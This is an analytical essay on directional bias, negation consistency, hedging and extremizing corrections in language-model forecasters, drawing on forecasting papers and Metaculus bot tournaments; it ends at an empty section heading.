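Most of the events in Pratt's set did not happen, as is usual in forecasting tournaments. To see why this matters, suppose that 20 of 100 events happen. Eva has real information and gives 60% to each event that will happen and 40% to each one that won't. Finn says 20% to every question out of habit. Gita knows nothing about the individual events, but she knows that a fifth of such events happen, so she also says 20% to every question.

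| Forecaster | Brier score, as asked | Brier score, reversed | Weighted Brier score, as asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Finn | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Gita | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

Eva is always off by 0.4, so her mean squared error is 0.16. Finn and Gita also get 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. On the reversed questions, 80 of the 100 events happen. Gita switches to 80%, but Finn still says 20% and gets 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.52.

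Pratt and colleagues' weighted Brier score gives equal weight to the events that happened and those that didn't, so Finn gets (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34 and no longer ties with Eva. But Gita gets the same penalty, even though she had a good reason for her low numbers. In the table, only the score for the reversed questions differs between Finn and Gita.

PaLM 2 was partly like Finn. Its Brier score was 0.122 on the original events and 0.181 on the reversed ones. The lean explains only some of the increase. The published scores imply that about 26% of the events happened, while the reversed forecasts imply an average probability of 39.7%. That 14-point error adds 0.02 to the Brier score. The other 0.04 means that PaLM 2 was also worse at judging individual events when the question was phrased negatively.

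A lean toward yes can look like skill just as easily when most of the correct answers are yes. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) scored six models on yes-or-no questions about science whose correct answer was yes, and on altered versions whose correct answer was no. One model was right on 93% of the original questions and 9% of the altered ones. GPT-OSS leaned toward no, with 18% and 78%, and GPT-5.4 leaned moderately toward yes, with 64% and 40%. After a correction for the lean, all six scored between 45% and 52%, about what guessing would achieve.

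*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that questions a language model writes from news articles can be so specific that a reasonable forecaster would expect a no, while a forecaster who knows where they came from will do much better. Paleka and colleagues used such questions and expected most of them to resolve yes, so they had a model replace the people, places or organisations in some of them with others.

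### Yes and no leans outside forecasting

Two larger studies also found directional bias in models' yes-or-no answers, but neither tested forecasting. Braun's models classified legal texts, and the other study tested logical inference. Models may not show the same bias when they estimate probabilities for future events.

Braun found a lean toward "no" in English but no clear equivalent in German or Polish. The English yes-or-no questions were about the first of the two original options, and all five models chose that option less often than before, which so far is the opposite of acquiescence.

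When asked whether they disagreed, all five models answered "no" less often than their answers under the neutral wording imply. The counts therefore don't support Braun's conclusion that the models favour the word "no" itself, which is based on four of the five also seeming to lean toward "no" on this question. Here, "no" means the first option. Llama-3.1-8B had chosen that option for 2,915 of 3,394 English items under the neutral wording, so a consistent model would have answered "no" about 2,915 times, but it did so only 1,390 times. Braun treats this as a rise by comparing it with the 479 times the model had chosen the second option, when it should be compared with 2,915. In both kinds of question the models moved away from the first option, so they seem to have become readier to reject the statement under discussion, whether that took a "yes" or a "no".

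Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". One prompt states that a man called Savir must be at a party and asks whether it is true that he will probably be there. They measured each model's lean toward yes or no as its accuracy when the correct answer was yes minus its accuracy when the correct answer was no. Fifteen models leaned toward yes and fourteen toward no. The values ranged from +0.84 for the smallest Qwen3 model to −0.66 for a small Gemma 4 model, and the sign changed several times across Qwen3 sizes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.10 and GPT-5.4-mini scored −0.34, and for both models the sign was the opposite of their Skew in OptimismBench.

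The wording of a reversed question also affected accuracy on this benchmark. Across the 29 models, accuracy was 52% on questions with "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 34% when those words were replaced with "not correct" or "not valid", though both wordings call for the same judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 79% to 18%, and its share of yes answers rose from 24% to 85%. Hasan and colleagues explain that a question with "not" can sound like a request for agreement. A forecasting question such as "Will the bill not pass?" has the same ambiguity, so "Will the bill fail to pass?" may be a safer reversal.

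### Negation checks on newer forecasters

Paleka and colleagues made the reversal of forecasting questions into a routine test, the negation check. If a model gives p to an event and r to its opposite, the profit that a trader can lock in is

−2 log(√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r))

A question and its reverse fail the check if the measure of their inconsistency reaches 0.01, roughly the value for answers of 50% and 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed on 58% of the pairs from forecasting sites and 52% of the pairs from news articles. But it failed nearly as often, on 56% and 53%, when Paleka and colleagues rephrased the question without changing its meaning. Most of these failures may therefore have little to do with a bias toward yes or no, since a model that gives a different number each time it is asked a question will fail both checks.

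*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the same pairs to test Qwen3-8B before and after reinforcement learning on forecasting questions. Violations on rephrased questions fell by a third, but the average negation violation rose from 0.043 to 0.063. That is about the change from answering 50% to a question and 70% to its negation, to answering 50% and 74%. Noise doesn't explain this result, because a model that had only become noisier would have done worse on both checks. The training may have strengthened a directional bias or weakened the model's handling of negative wording. The measure doesn't record the direction of a violation, so it can't help to decide between them.

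Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, ran a larger check using GPT-5.1 with web search. They took 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, which draws on prediction markets and on datasets such as economic statistics, and had Claude Opus 4.7 write the reversals. The mean squared difference between p + r and 1 was 0.047, so the two forecasts typically added up to about 22 points more or less than 100%. Most of this was noise, because averaging ten runs of every question cut the squared error by 76%, to 0.011, and averaging would not have removed a stable lean. The remaining 0.011 is consistent with a lean of at most about five points per answer.

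Yuan and colleagues report only the size of this error, but another of their experiments makes it possible to work out the direction. They multiplied every forecast by the same number below 1, written here as 1 − λ, and the negation error fell by 0.0048. If e stands for p + r − 1, the change in the mean squared error is

−2λ(mean e + mean e²) + λ²(1 + 2 mean e + mean e²)

The pairs must have added up to more than 1 on average, by at least 2.6 points. If they had averaged exactly 1, mean e would be zero, and no choice of λ could have reduced the error by more than 0.0021. GPT-5.1 therefore leaned toward yes in this test, by between one and five points per answer. PaLM 2's lean was larger and toward no.

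### Averaging a question with its reverse

The simplest fix is to ask the question both ways and average p with 1 − r, which removes Skew. If a model gives 10% to an event (p) and 70% to its opposite (r), the average is (10% + 30%)/2 = 20%. Paleka and colleagues average the log-odds instead, which gives about 18% here. On GPT-4o-mini, their method made forecasts more consistent but not reliably more accurate.

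A little algebra shows why the gain in accuracy can be so small. For the plain average,

Brier(average) = ½ Brier(original) + ½ Brier(reversed) − ¼ mean (p + r − 1)²

The average can never score worse than the mean of the two scores. Andrews and Sarkar note that earlier work has shown more generally that incoherent forecasts can be improved on average across events, regardless of what happens. But the formula doesn't guarantee that the average will beat the original question's score, which is what matters to someone who would otherwise have asked only that question.

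In Yuan's test, the Brier score was 0.1517 for the original questions and 0.1765 for the reversed ones. The formula gives 0.1524 for the average of the two, slightly worse than the original wording alone. Asking the original question again would have been a better use of the extra request. Ten runs of it lowered the score to 0.142, so two runs should reach about 0.146. Giving the original wording three quarters of the weight would have improved the average to 0.149, but would have canceled only half of the lean. For a plain average to match the original score with PaLM 2, the two versions of a forecast would have had to differ by a root mean square of about 34 points.

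More elaborate corrections also suggest that forecasts can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. When Yuan and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts for a group of related questions consistent, the forecasts became perfectly consistent, but their Brier score worsened by 4%. They then trained a smaller model to revise the forecasts after reading GPT-5.1's reasoning on all the questions in the group. This reduced the negation error by 89% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the negation error still fell by 85%, but the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. A version that read ten runs of the same question, with no reversed or related questions, improved the Brier score by 8.9%. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from the reasoning, and little from the reversed questions.

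Averaging also leaves every error that the two wordings share, including optimism, status quo bias and hedging. As Paleka and colleagues point out, a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation check. For PaLM 2, the average of p and 1 − r was 32.5%, almost the same as the prediction market's 32.8%, while about 26% of the events happened. Its lean toward no had offset an over-prediction of about seven points, so removing the lean would have made its signed error worse. With 78 events, an over-prediction of that size could be due to luck, but removing one bias can increase the error whenever another bias has the opposite sign.

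## Forecasts pulled toward 50% and the correction that pushes them out

Averaging a question with its reverse does not remove hedging, so correcting for hedging requires comparing forecasts with outcomes. If events forecast at 60% happen 70% of the time and those forecast at 40% happen 30% of the time, the forecasts should be further from 50%.

Bridgewater AIA Labs, a research group at the investment firm Bridgewater, built a correction of this kind into its forecasting system, described in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025). Ten copies of a language model, normally OpenAI's o3, separately search the news and forecast the same event. A supervisor, which is another model run, looks for disagreements among the ten and searches for facts that would settle them. The system averages the ten forecasts and replaces that average with the supervisor's forecast only when the supervisor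 has high confidence in the change. The last step pushes the result away from 50%.

Alur and colleagues added that step because they believe language models hedge. They write that an event with a true chance of 85% often gets a forecast of about 60%. Even when the outcome is certain, a model often stops at 95%, with the explanation that something unexpected might happen. They say this habit "likely" comes from RLHF. They also report that changing the prompt did little to reduce it, though they give no figures.

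Their appendix contains two excerpts from o3's reasoning. In one, o3 forecast whether an index of US corporate bonds would be higher on 20 August 2024 than on 21 July. It found that the index rises in about 61% of months, then lowered its forecast from 62% to 60%, citing the Federal Reserve and the coming election. In the other, it forecast whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record on 20 August. It estimated, from how long the record had lasted, that the chance of it surviving any given week was above 99%. It then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% "to hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns". The index rose, and Cielo kept the record.

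In these excerpts, o3 lowers its forecasts by only a point or two, far less than a cut from 85% to 60%. The cuts may not have been mistakes. A forecast of 60% is almost exactly the base rate that o3 had found, and one good month for bonds can't show that it was too low. The swimming question covered the Paris Olympics, where the world's best sprinters would race over 50 metres, so a 3% chance of a new record seems sensible. The correction's effect on the scores is better evidence.

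### Stretching the log-odds

The correction is Platt scaling, which changes a forecast's log-odds:

new log-odds = slope × old log-odds + intercept

The AIA Forecaster uses a slope of √3, about 1.73, and no intercept. A forecast of 70% has odds of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, and the logarithm of 2.33 is 0.85. Multiplying by 1.73 gives 1.47, which corresponds to odds of 4.34 and a probability of 4.34/5.34, or 81%. Other forecasts change as follows:

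| Original forecast | Forecast after a slope of √3 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 70% | 81% |
| 80% | 92% |
| 90% | 98% |
| 97% | 99.8% |

Forecasts below 50% move down by the same amounts, so 30% becomes 19%. Pushing forecasts away from 50% is sometimes called extremizing. No forecast crosses 50%, and the shift in percentage points is largest between 70% and 80%. Alur and colleagues found that the biggest improvements in their scores came from forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%.

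Stretching forecasts away from 50% improves accuracy on average only if they were too cautious. Under the Brier score, moving a forecast from 70% to 81% improves the expected score only if such events happen more than about 76% of the time, the midpoint of the two forecasts. If they happen 70% of the time, the change worsens the expected score by 0.013 per question. In the bond example, the correction would have raised o3's forecast from 60% to 67%, well above the base rate of 61%. If the event's true chance had been 85%, the correction would have been far too small, since moving from 60% to 85% takes a slope of 4.3.

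On 498 ForecastBench questions, with forecasts dated July 2024, the correction paid off:

| Correction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None (average of ten forecasts) | 0.1140 |
| Fixed slope of √3 | 0.1076 |
| Platt scaling fitted on the same benchmark | 0.1071 |
| Platt scaling fitted on another benchmark | 0.1104 |

Alur and colleagues fitted the correction on the same benchmark by leaving out each question in turn and fitting on the others. This did only slightly better than the fixed slope. Fitting on an older set of questions from other researchers gave a little over half the improvement, so the best correction for one set of questions may not be the best for another. Two alternatives to Platt scaling, linear regression and a more flexible curve called isotonic regression, helped less when fitted on the same benchmark.

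Some of the 0.0064 improvement from the fixed slope may be due to the supervisor. The paper also gives 0.1076 as the score of the complete system, which includes the supervisor, and the supervisor alone improved the score to 0.1125. If the corrected forecasts include the supervisor's changes, the slope contributed 0.0049.

Either way, the step was large enough to affect the paper's headline comparison. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.1110 on the same questions. The plain average of o3's forecasts was slightly behind them and the finished system was slightly ahead, though that lead could easily be due to chance. To make the comparison fair, Alur and colleagues also tried a range of slopes on the superforecasters' forecasts. The system, with its slope of √3, still beat the superforecasters with their best slope.

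### When hedging looks like a lean toward yes

Hedging pulls forecasts toward 50% from either side, but it can still bias the average forecast in one direction. Suppose a model forecasts 100 events, of which 75 have a true chance of 10% and 25 have a true chance of 90%, so the average chance is 30%. If the model divides the correct log-odds by √3, it gives 22% to the unlikely events and 78% to the likely ones, and its average forecast is 36%. That is six points too high because hedging raises the forecasts for the unlikely events, which outnumber the likely ones.

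A second model has a real lean toward yes. It adds 0.58 to the log-odds of every forecast, which also brings its mean forecast to 36%. The table shows each model uncorrected and with the correction meant for the other model's error.

| Forecasts | 75 unlikely events | 25 likely events | Mean forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chances | 10% | 90% | 30% | 0.090 |
| Hedging | 22% | 78% | 36% | 0.104 |
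| Hedging, with an intercept of −0.37 | 16% | 71% | 30% | 0.102 |
| Lean toward yes | 17% | 94% | 36% | 0.094 |
| Lean toward yes, with a slope of 1.3 | 11% | 97% | 33% | 0.091 |

A slope of √3 would restore the hedging model's forecasts to the true chances, and an intercept of −0.58 would do the same for the leaning model. Correcting the hedging model with an intercept instead would give it the right mean and a signed error of zero, but it would forecast 71% for the likely events, whose true chance is 90%. A researcher who checked only the signed error would wrongly conclude that the correction had worked.

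The leaning model in the last row doesn't hedge, yet a slope of 1.3 removes about 60% of its avoidable error, because most of the events are unlikely and stretching lowers their forecasts. So on a set of questions that mostly resolve no, a better score after stretching doesn't prove that the forecaster was hedging. Fitting the slope and intercept together would separate hedging from leaning. For this model, it would give a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.58. The AIA Forecaster's fixed correction has only a slope, and Alur and colleagues don't report what intercept would have suited their forecasts.

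Reversing the questions would also distinguish the two models. The hedging model's forecasts would go from six points too high on average to six points too low, while the leaning model's would still be about five points too high.

### What averaging does

An average can be too close to 50% even if none of the forecasters hedges. Suppose two scouts are forecasting a match that can't end in a draw, and the teams looked evenly matched until today. One scout has heard only that the home team's best striker has recovered from an injury, and the other has heard only that the visitors' goalkeeper is ill. Either piece of news alone justifies a 70% chance of a home win, so both scouts forecast 70%, and their average is 70%. But someone who had heard both pieces of news, and had no reason to think them connected, would multiply the odds and get (7/3) × (7/3) ≈ 5.4 to 1, or a probability of 84%.

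Moving a forecast from 70% to 84% takes a slope of 2. If both scouts had heard the same news, 70% would be right and the slope should be 1. The best slope for an average therefore depends on how much of their information the forecasters share. The AIA Forecaster uses a slope of √3, which Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden proposed in 2022 for combining expert judgements. Alur and colleagues adopted it to avoid fitting a slope to their own benchmark.

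The superforecasters' results show that stretching forecasts away from 50% can work well for people. Their forecast for each question was the median of about eight individual forecasts, and the slope that gave these medians the best score was 1.72, close to √3. The superforecasters weren't trained with RLHF, so when a model's combined forecast needs stretching, that is not, on its own, evidence that the model's training caused it.

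The AIA Forecaster's own best slope was higher, at 2.27, which is some evidence that o3 itself hedges. Ten copies of one model, all searching for news on the same question, probably share more of their information than eight people do, so combining their forecasts should require a smaller slope. The evidence isn't strong, because the score hardly changes between these slopes. Fitting the correction on the same benchmark improved the score by only 0.0005 over the fixed √3. The best slope for o3's individual forecasts would help, since averaging plays no part in them, but the paper gives slopes only for combined forecasts.

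Averaging percentages also pulls forecasts near 0% and 100% toward 50%. On the log-odds scale, 81% and 99% are about equally far from 95%, but their plain average is 90%. Averaging would therefore make a model look too cautious even if its runs scattered evenly around the right log-odds. This seems to have mattered little for o3. The median of its ten forecasts, which is less sensitive to the problem, scored 0.1138, against 0.1140 for the plain average. Averaging the log-odds and then multiplying by √3 gave 0.1085, no better than stretching the plain average.

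Sometimes a software rule pulls forecasts toward 50%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that can count a failed run as a forecast of 50%. If four runs give 95% and the fifth fails, the plain average falls to 86%, while averaging the log-odds gives 91%. The system also won't submit a forecast below 2% or above 98%. This limit makes it slightly too cautious on some kinds of ForecastBench question that almost never resolve yes, such as whether armed conflict in a country will increase tenfold.

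### Whether RLHF is to blame

Alur and colleagues don't test their explanation. They didn't compare a model before and after RLHF, and o3's training differs from a base model's in many other ways. In the experiments that do isolate the effect of RLHF, it made models more confident.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two open models before and after training on human preferences. The models answered multiple-choice common-sense questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. Their ratings were spread out before this training and mostly near the top of the scale afterwards, whether the developers had used a separate reward model or trained directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

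To find out why, Leng and colleagues examined the reward models. They attached a high confidence rating (7 to 10) to one copy of an answer and a low rating (0 to 3) to another. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when people had rejected the answer. Training on these rewards therefore encourages a model to state high confidence every time.

They then trained again from the same starting model with a new reward model, which gave higher scores to good answers with high confidence ratings and to bad answers with low ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, this reduced the expected calibration error of a Llama 3 model by 6.4 percentage points compared with ordinary RLHF, and accuracy rose slightly. They also used the ordinary reward model with the same confidence-rating prompts, and calibration was worse than with the new one. This suggests that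 the reward itself affected the overconfidence, at least in these small models.

This evidence concerns a model's confidence that its own answer is correct, not the probability of an event, but one can easily be converted to the other when the forecast is a yes-or-no answer. A model that answers "no" when asked whether a railway line will reopen, and is 90% confident in that answer, gives reopening a 10% chance. If RLHF raised its confidence to 95%, the forecast would fall to 5%. If the result carries over to forecasting in this way, RLHF would push forecasts away from 50%, which is the opposite of hedging.

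But a model can be entirely confident in its estimate that the chance of reopening is 60%, and that estimate can still be too close to 50%. Human raters might reward both an assured tone and a moderate number, especially as they usually can't know how the event will turn out. A forecast of 60% also looks less foolish than one of 95% if the event doesn't happen. RLHF could cause hedging in this way, but Leng and colleagues tested questions with known answers, so their experiments can't confirm it or rule it out.

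As with acquiescence, a developer could settle whether RLHF causes hedging by training the same starting model with different rewards. The developer would give every version the same forecasting questions and news, then fit a slope and an intercept to single forecasts from each. If RLHF does cause hedging, the best-fitting slope should rise after RLHF and depend on the reward.

### The same correction on other systems

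Metaculus has also tried Platt scaling on bots, whose forecasts in its 2024 tournaments had stayed closer to 50% than those of professional forecasters. For the first two quarters of 2025, recalibration improved the bots' Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, two and a half times the improvement for the AIA Forecaster, and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The bots' probabilities therefore needed adjusting, but not necessarily away from 50%. Platt scaling can also improve scores with a slope below 1, which pulls forecasts toward 50%, or with an intercept that corrects a lean toward yes or no.

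Another result from the Metaculus tournaments is evidence for pulling extreme forecasts inward instead. Among the prize-winning bots of autumn 2025, those that capped their forecasts at a chosen minimum and maximum tended to score better, with a correlation of 0.48. These bots may have been better for other reasons, but both findings could also be true, because a bot can be too cautious on most questions and still misread a few so badly that it gives 97% to something that doesn't happen.

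A slope of √3 would turn that 97% into 99.8%. The Brier score for the question would get only slightly worse, rising from 0.94 to 0.995. But Metaculus uses scores based on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to the actual outcome. This probability would fall from 3% to 0.24%, and the penalty, in natural logarithms, would grow from 3.5 to 6.0. A correction that looks safe by the Brier score can therefore badly hurt a forecaster's score in a tournament.

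Murphy tested Platt scaling on a system that searches for news and updates a written summary of the evidence before each new step. The correction gave no clear overall improvement with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 400 ForecastBench questions. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, it produced small gains on the Brier Index of 0.7 points when the prompt included the prediction market's price and 1.5 points when it didn't. The index runs from 0 to 100 and equals 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a 1.5-point gain from an index of 70 lowers the Brier score from 0.090 to about 0.081.

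The market price may reduce the need for correction because the model can stay close to a forecast that is already well calibrated. Kimi's gains may also come partly from failed runs. In other early tests of the system, Kimi submitted forecasts for only 82% of market questions, and for 6% when it didn't keep the written summary.

Murphy also reports that forecasts tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic and other statistics. The DBnomics forecasts came from a simple statistical tool that looks for similar patterns in past data. Murphy used it instead of the language model because the model struggled with seasonal figures such as temperatures. The underconfidence on those questions is therefore not evidence of hedging by a language model or of any effect of RLHF.

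To correct for these differences, Murphy gave each source of questions its own addition to the intercept, but used one slope for all the sources. Changing the intercept moves all of a source's forecasts in the same direction. Correcting overconfidence requires lowering high forecasts and raising low ones, which takes a slope below 1. If the separate intercepts helped, they probably corrected a lean toward yes or no within each source.

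Murphy also tested a formula that could move the average of several runs toward 50% when the runs disagreed. The best setting was no movement, which suggests the averages weren't too extreme overall. But the formula could only move forecasts toward 50%, so the test couldn't detect whether they were already too close to it.

The clearest failure of the correction comes from Bridgewater AIA Labs itself. Yuan and colleagues, who include *AIA Forecaster*'s first author, applied the slope of √3 to GPT-5.1's forecasts for their 1,587 ForecastBench questions, and the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. This happened even though their prompt had warned GPT-5.1 that the scoring would penalise overconfidence, which, if it had any effect, should have encouraged the hedging that the correction is meant to undo.

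Yuan and colleagues tried only one slope, 1.73, so their result doesn't rule out slight hedging by GPT-5.1. A model that hedges slightly might do best with a slope of 1.2 and still do worse with 1.73 than with no correction. But the result makes it very unlikely that these forecasts were hedged enough to need a slope of 2.27, which worked best for the AIA Forecaster.

One likely reason for the difference is the number of runs. The paper describes the stretched forecasts as averages of several runs, but the score it gives for them before correction, 0.1517, is the score for single runs. The average of ten runs scored 0.1417. Averaging ten independent runs removes nine tenths of their random variance, so the gap between these two scores implies that a single run typically fell about ten percentage points from the model's average for the question. The same calculation for o3, using the AIA Forecaster's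 scores for single and averaged forecasts, gives about seven points.

Stretching forecasts away from 50% also amplifies random variation between runs. If GPT-5.1's average forecast is 50% and one run gives 60%, the correction turns that 60% into 67%. Noise alone can therefore make a slope above 1 harmful, even for a model whose forecasts are too close to 50% on average. The correction also makes related forecasts less consistent, and the negation error rose by 61% after it was applied.

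A different adjustment did help GPT-5.1 a little. In a test by Yuan and colleagues, multiplying every forecast by the same number below 1, which had reduced the negation error, also improved the Brier score to 0.1498. Lowering all the forecasts counteracts GPT-5.1's small lean toward yes, but it also shrinks the random scatter, so correcting the lean may account for only part of the improvement.

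The AIA Forecaster and GPT-5.1 tests also used different models, prompts, searches and questions, any of which could have changed the best slope. Yuan and colleagues already have the forecasts to check how much of the disagreement comes from noise, by stretching the ten-run averages. If a slope above 1 improved those averages, the next step would be to give each run the same news. If the averages still needed stretching, it would be harder to explain this by the runs having found different information.

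## Status quo and base rates in the Metaculus bot tournaments

Alur and colleagues tested the AIA Forecaster mainly on events that had already happened, so its searches could turn up the answer. According to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), such leaks affected 1.65% of the AIA Forecaster's search results. Metaculus' bot tournaments avoid this problem because the bots forecast before anyone knows the outcome.

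The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus opened a question every two hours and closed it after an hour and a half. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus had chosen for their records on the site, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, but the bots couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus then picked the ten bots that had done best on the questions the professionals hadn't answered, and compared the bots' median forecast with the professionals' median on yes-or-no questions.

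The head-to-head score for a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / professionals' probability for it)

If an event happens after the bots gave it 60% and the professionals gave it 75%, the bots score −22. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about four fifths of the probability that the professionals did.

### Bots and professionals in 2024

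In the first tournament, in the third quarter of 2024, the bot team scored −11.3. Its forecasts were rarely below 20%, while the professionals were willing to go below 2% or above 90%. The professionals' average forecast was 36 percentage points higher for events that happened than for events that didn't. For the bots, the difference was only 21 points. Metaculus concluded that the bots knew less, which is probably right, though hedging would also shrink the difference.

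The bots' forecasts also tended to be too high. Metaculus sorted them into five groups by probability, and in one group the forecasts averaged 29% but only 12% of the events happened. With 113 questions in all, each group has about 23, so roughly three events happened where the forecasts implied six or seven. That gap could be chance, but Metaculus reports that the bots' calibration curve was noticeably below the line of perfect calibration. It describes this as a positive bias, a tendency to expect events that don't happen, and suggests an adjustment that would turn a forecast of 30% into 20%.

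Hedging alone would have put the upper part of the curve above the line, because events that a hedger puts at 70% happen more often than that. A lean toward yes fits the curve better, and it also fits the bots' five worst results against the professionals, all of which came from forecasts of 70% to 75% for events that didn't happen. In its next report, Metaculus nonetheless described the same team as having looked underconfident, a fault that needs a different correction.

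That report covers the fourth quarter of 2024, when the bot "team" was a single bot, pgodzinai, built by the software engineer Phil Godzin. Metaculus found it well calibrated. Its forecasts averaged 50% for events that happened and 24% for events that didn't. About a third of the questions resolved yes, so its overall mean was about 33% and its signed error was close to zero. The professionals separated the two kinds of event better, with a gap of 44 points between their averages, compared with 26 for the bot. Because the bot was well calibrated, its more moderate forecasts probably reflected limited knowledge rather than hedging.

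Metaculus also lists the five questions on which the bot did worst against the professionals and the five on which it did best. The bot's forecast was lower than the professionals' on all ten, whereas the previous team's worst results came from forecasts that were too high. So even within a few months, the bots did not consistently err in one direction.

### How far the gap has closed

| Tournament | Bots' score, all questions | Bots' score, yes-or-no questions |
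|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −9.8 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −14.8 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −2.5 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | – |

The bots' apparent decline in early 2025 coincided with a change in the questions. *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* (Wilson and Bash, 2025) explains that Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions that quarter, and that the bots did very badly on multiple choice. The improvement between spring 2025 and spring 2026 is much clearer. The 95% interval for the score was −28.6 to −11.4 in the second quarter of 2025 and −4.9 to 2.4 a year later. The further change to −0.26 in summer 2026 could easily be due to chance.

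Individual bots have caught up more slowly than the bot team. In the second quarter of 2025, all ten professionals finished above every bot. Wilson reports that nine of them did so in spring 2026 and four in summer 2026. The result also depends on choosing good bots, because the median bot of the 274 in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

Other comparisons with top human forecasters have had similar results. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that many of the benchmark's market questions can be settled from sports or climate records and don't resemble its clients' problems. It also argues that the top systems may be copying market prices. Bots can't copy in the same way in the Metaculus comparison, because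 the professionals' forecasts are hidden and Metaculus tries to avoid questions with close counterparts elsewhere.

People and bots also compete against each other in the Metaculus Cup. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) counted five AI agents in the top ten of the summer cup in August. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies involved, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. In *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, AFP (2026) reported that AI systems took first and second place in the cup.

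A small gap in accuracy doesn't rule out a directional bias. Suppose an event has a 30% chance, the professionals say 30% and the bots say 20%. The bots' expected score is

100 × [0.3 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.7 × ln(0.8/0.7)] = −2.8

A ten-point lean toward no on every such question would therefore lower the bots' score by less than three points, which is well within the interval for spring 2026. The bots could have had a bias of that size and still finished practically level with the professionals.

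Calibration data would show the direction, but Metaculus's spring 2026 report doesn't include a calibration curve. The older published evidence mostly shows too much yes. In the second quarter of 2025, one bot maker told Metaculus that "positive bias" had been such a problem the quarter before that the bot now withheld every yes-or-no forecast above 50%. (The maker came to regret this, because other bots simply answered those questions correctly.)

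### What a test for status quo bias needs

A model with a status quo bias would give probabilities that are too low on questions about whether something will change. Low forecasts alone don't show this bias. In the Metaculus bot tournaments, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved no in spring 2026, and 80% did a year earlier, so a bot that usually gives low probabilities may just be right.

Looking only at the changes that did happen is worse, because any sound forecaster will seem biased. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a forecaster who assigns each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast for the cardinal who is elected, judged alone, looks 99 percentage points too low.

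The proper test is the signed error across all questions where yes means change, whether or not the change happened. Suppose there are 150 such questions. Change is fairly likely in 30 of them and happens in 18. It is unlikely in the other 120 and happens in 12. One bot forecasts 60% for each question in the first group and 10% for each in the second. Another forecasts 45% and 5%.

| Mean forecast | Sound bot | Status quo bot |
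|---|---|---|
| 30 changes that happened | 40% | 29% |
| 120 changes that didn't happen | 15% | 9% |
| All 150 questions | 20% | 13% |
| Signed error (20% happened) | 0 | −7 points |

The sound bot's average forecast is 60 points too low for changes that happened and 15 points too high for changes that didn't. There are four times as many changes that didn't happen, so the errors cancel exactly. Only the last row distinguishes the two bots.

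Even then, luck would typically move the signed error by almost three points, so −7 is good but not overwhelming evidence. The professionals and bots shared only 63 yes-or-no questions in spring 2026. With a similar mix of questions, luck would typically move the result by more than four points and could easily hide a seven-point bias. The whole tournament had roughly 170 yes-or-no questions, about enough for this test if yes meant change in nearly all of them.

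Yes probably didn't always mean a change from the status quo. In late 2024, one question was whether any more of Trump's Cabinet picks would drop out before the new year, and there yes plainly meant change. Another was whether New Zealand would report fewer than 275 cases of whooping cough over two weeks, which would be a change only if it was reporting at least that many at the time. For the question about Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, the answer depends on whether the designation was already in place when the question opened. Someone would have to sort the questions by hand, preferably before knowing the outcomes.

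The sorting would also produce a second group of questions, in which yes means that nothing changes. This group is needed to distinguish a status quo bias from a general lean toward no. A bot that leans toward no would have a negative signed error in both groups, while a bot with a status quo bias would have a negative error in the first group and a positive error in the second.

None of the 2024 calibration figures were split this way. The near-zero signed error of pgodzinai could hide a status quo bias if enough of its questions asked whether something would stay the same. The professionals' figures raise a similar doubt about people. Metaculus describes their average forecast as slightly over 50% for events that happened, and it was 44 points lower for the others. Their overall mean was therefore between 20% and 30%, though about a third of the questions resolved yes. If any forecasters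 in that tournament leaned toward no, it was more likely the professionals, but with fewer than 100 weighted questions the difference could also have been luck.

### An instruction to favour the status quo

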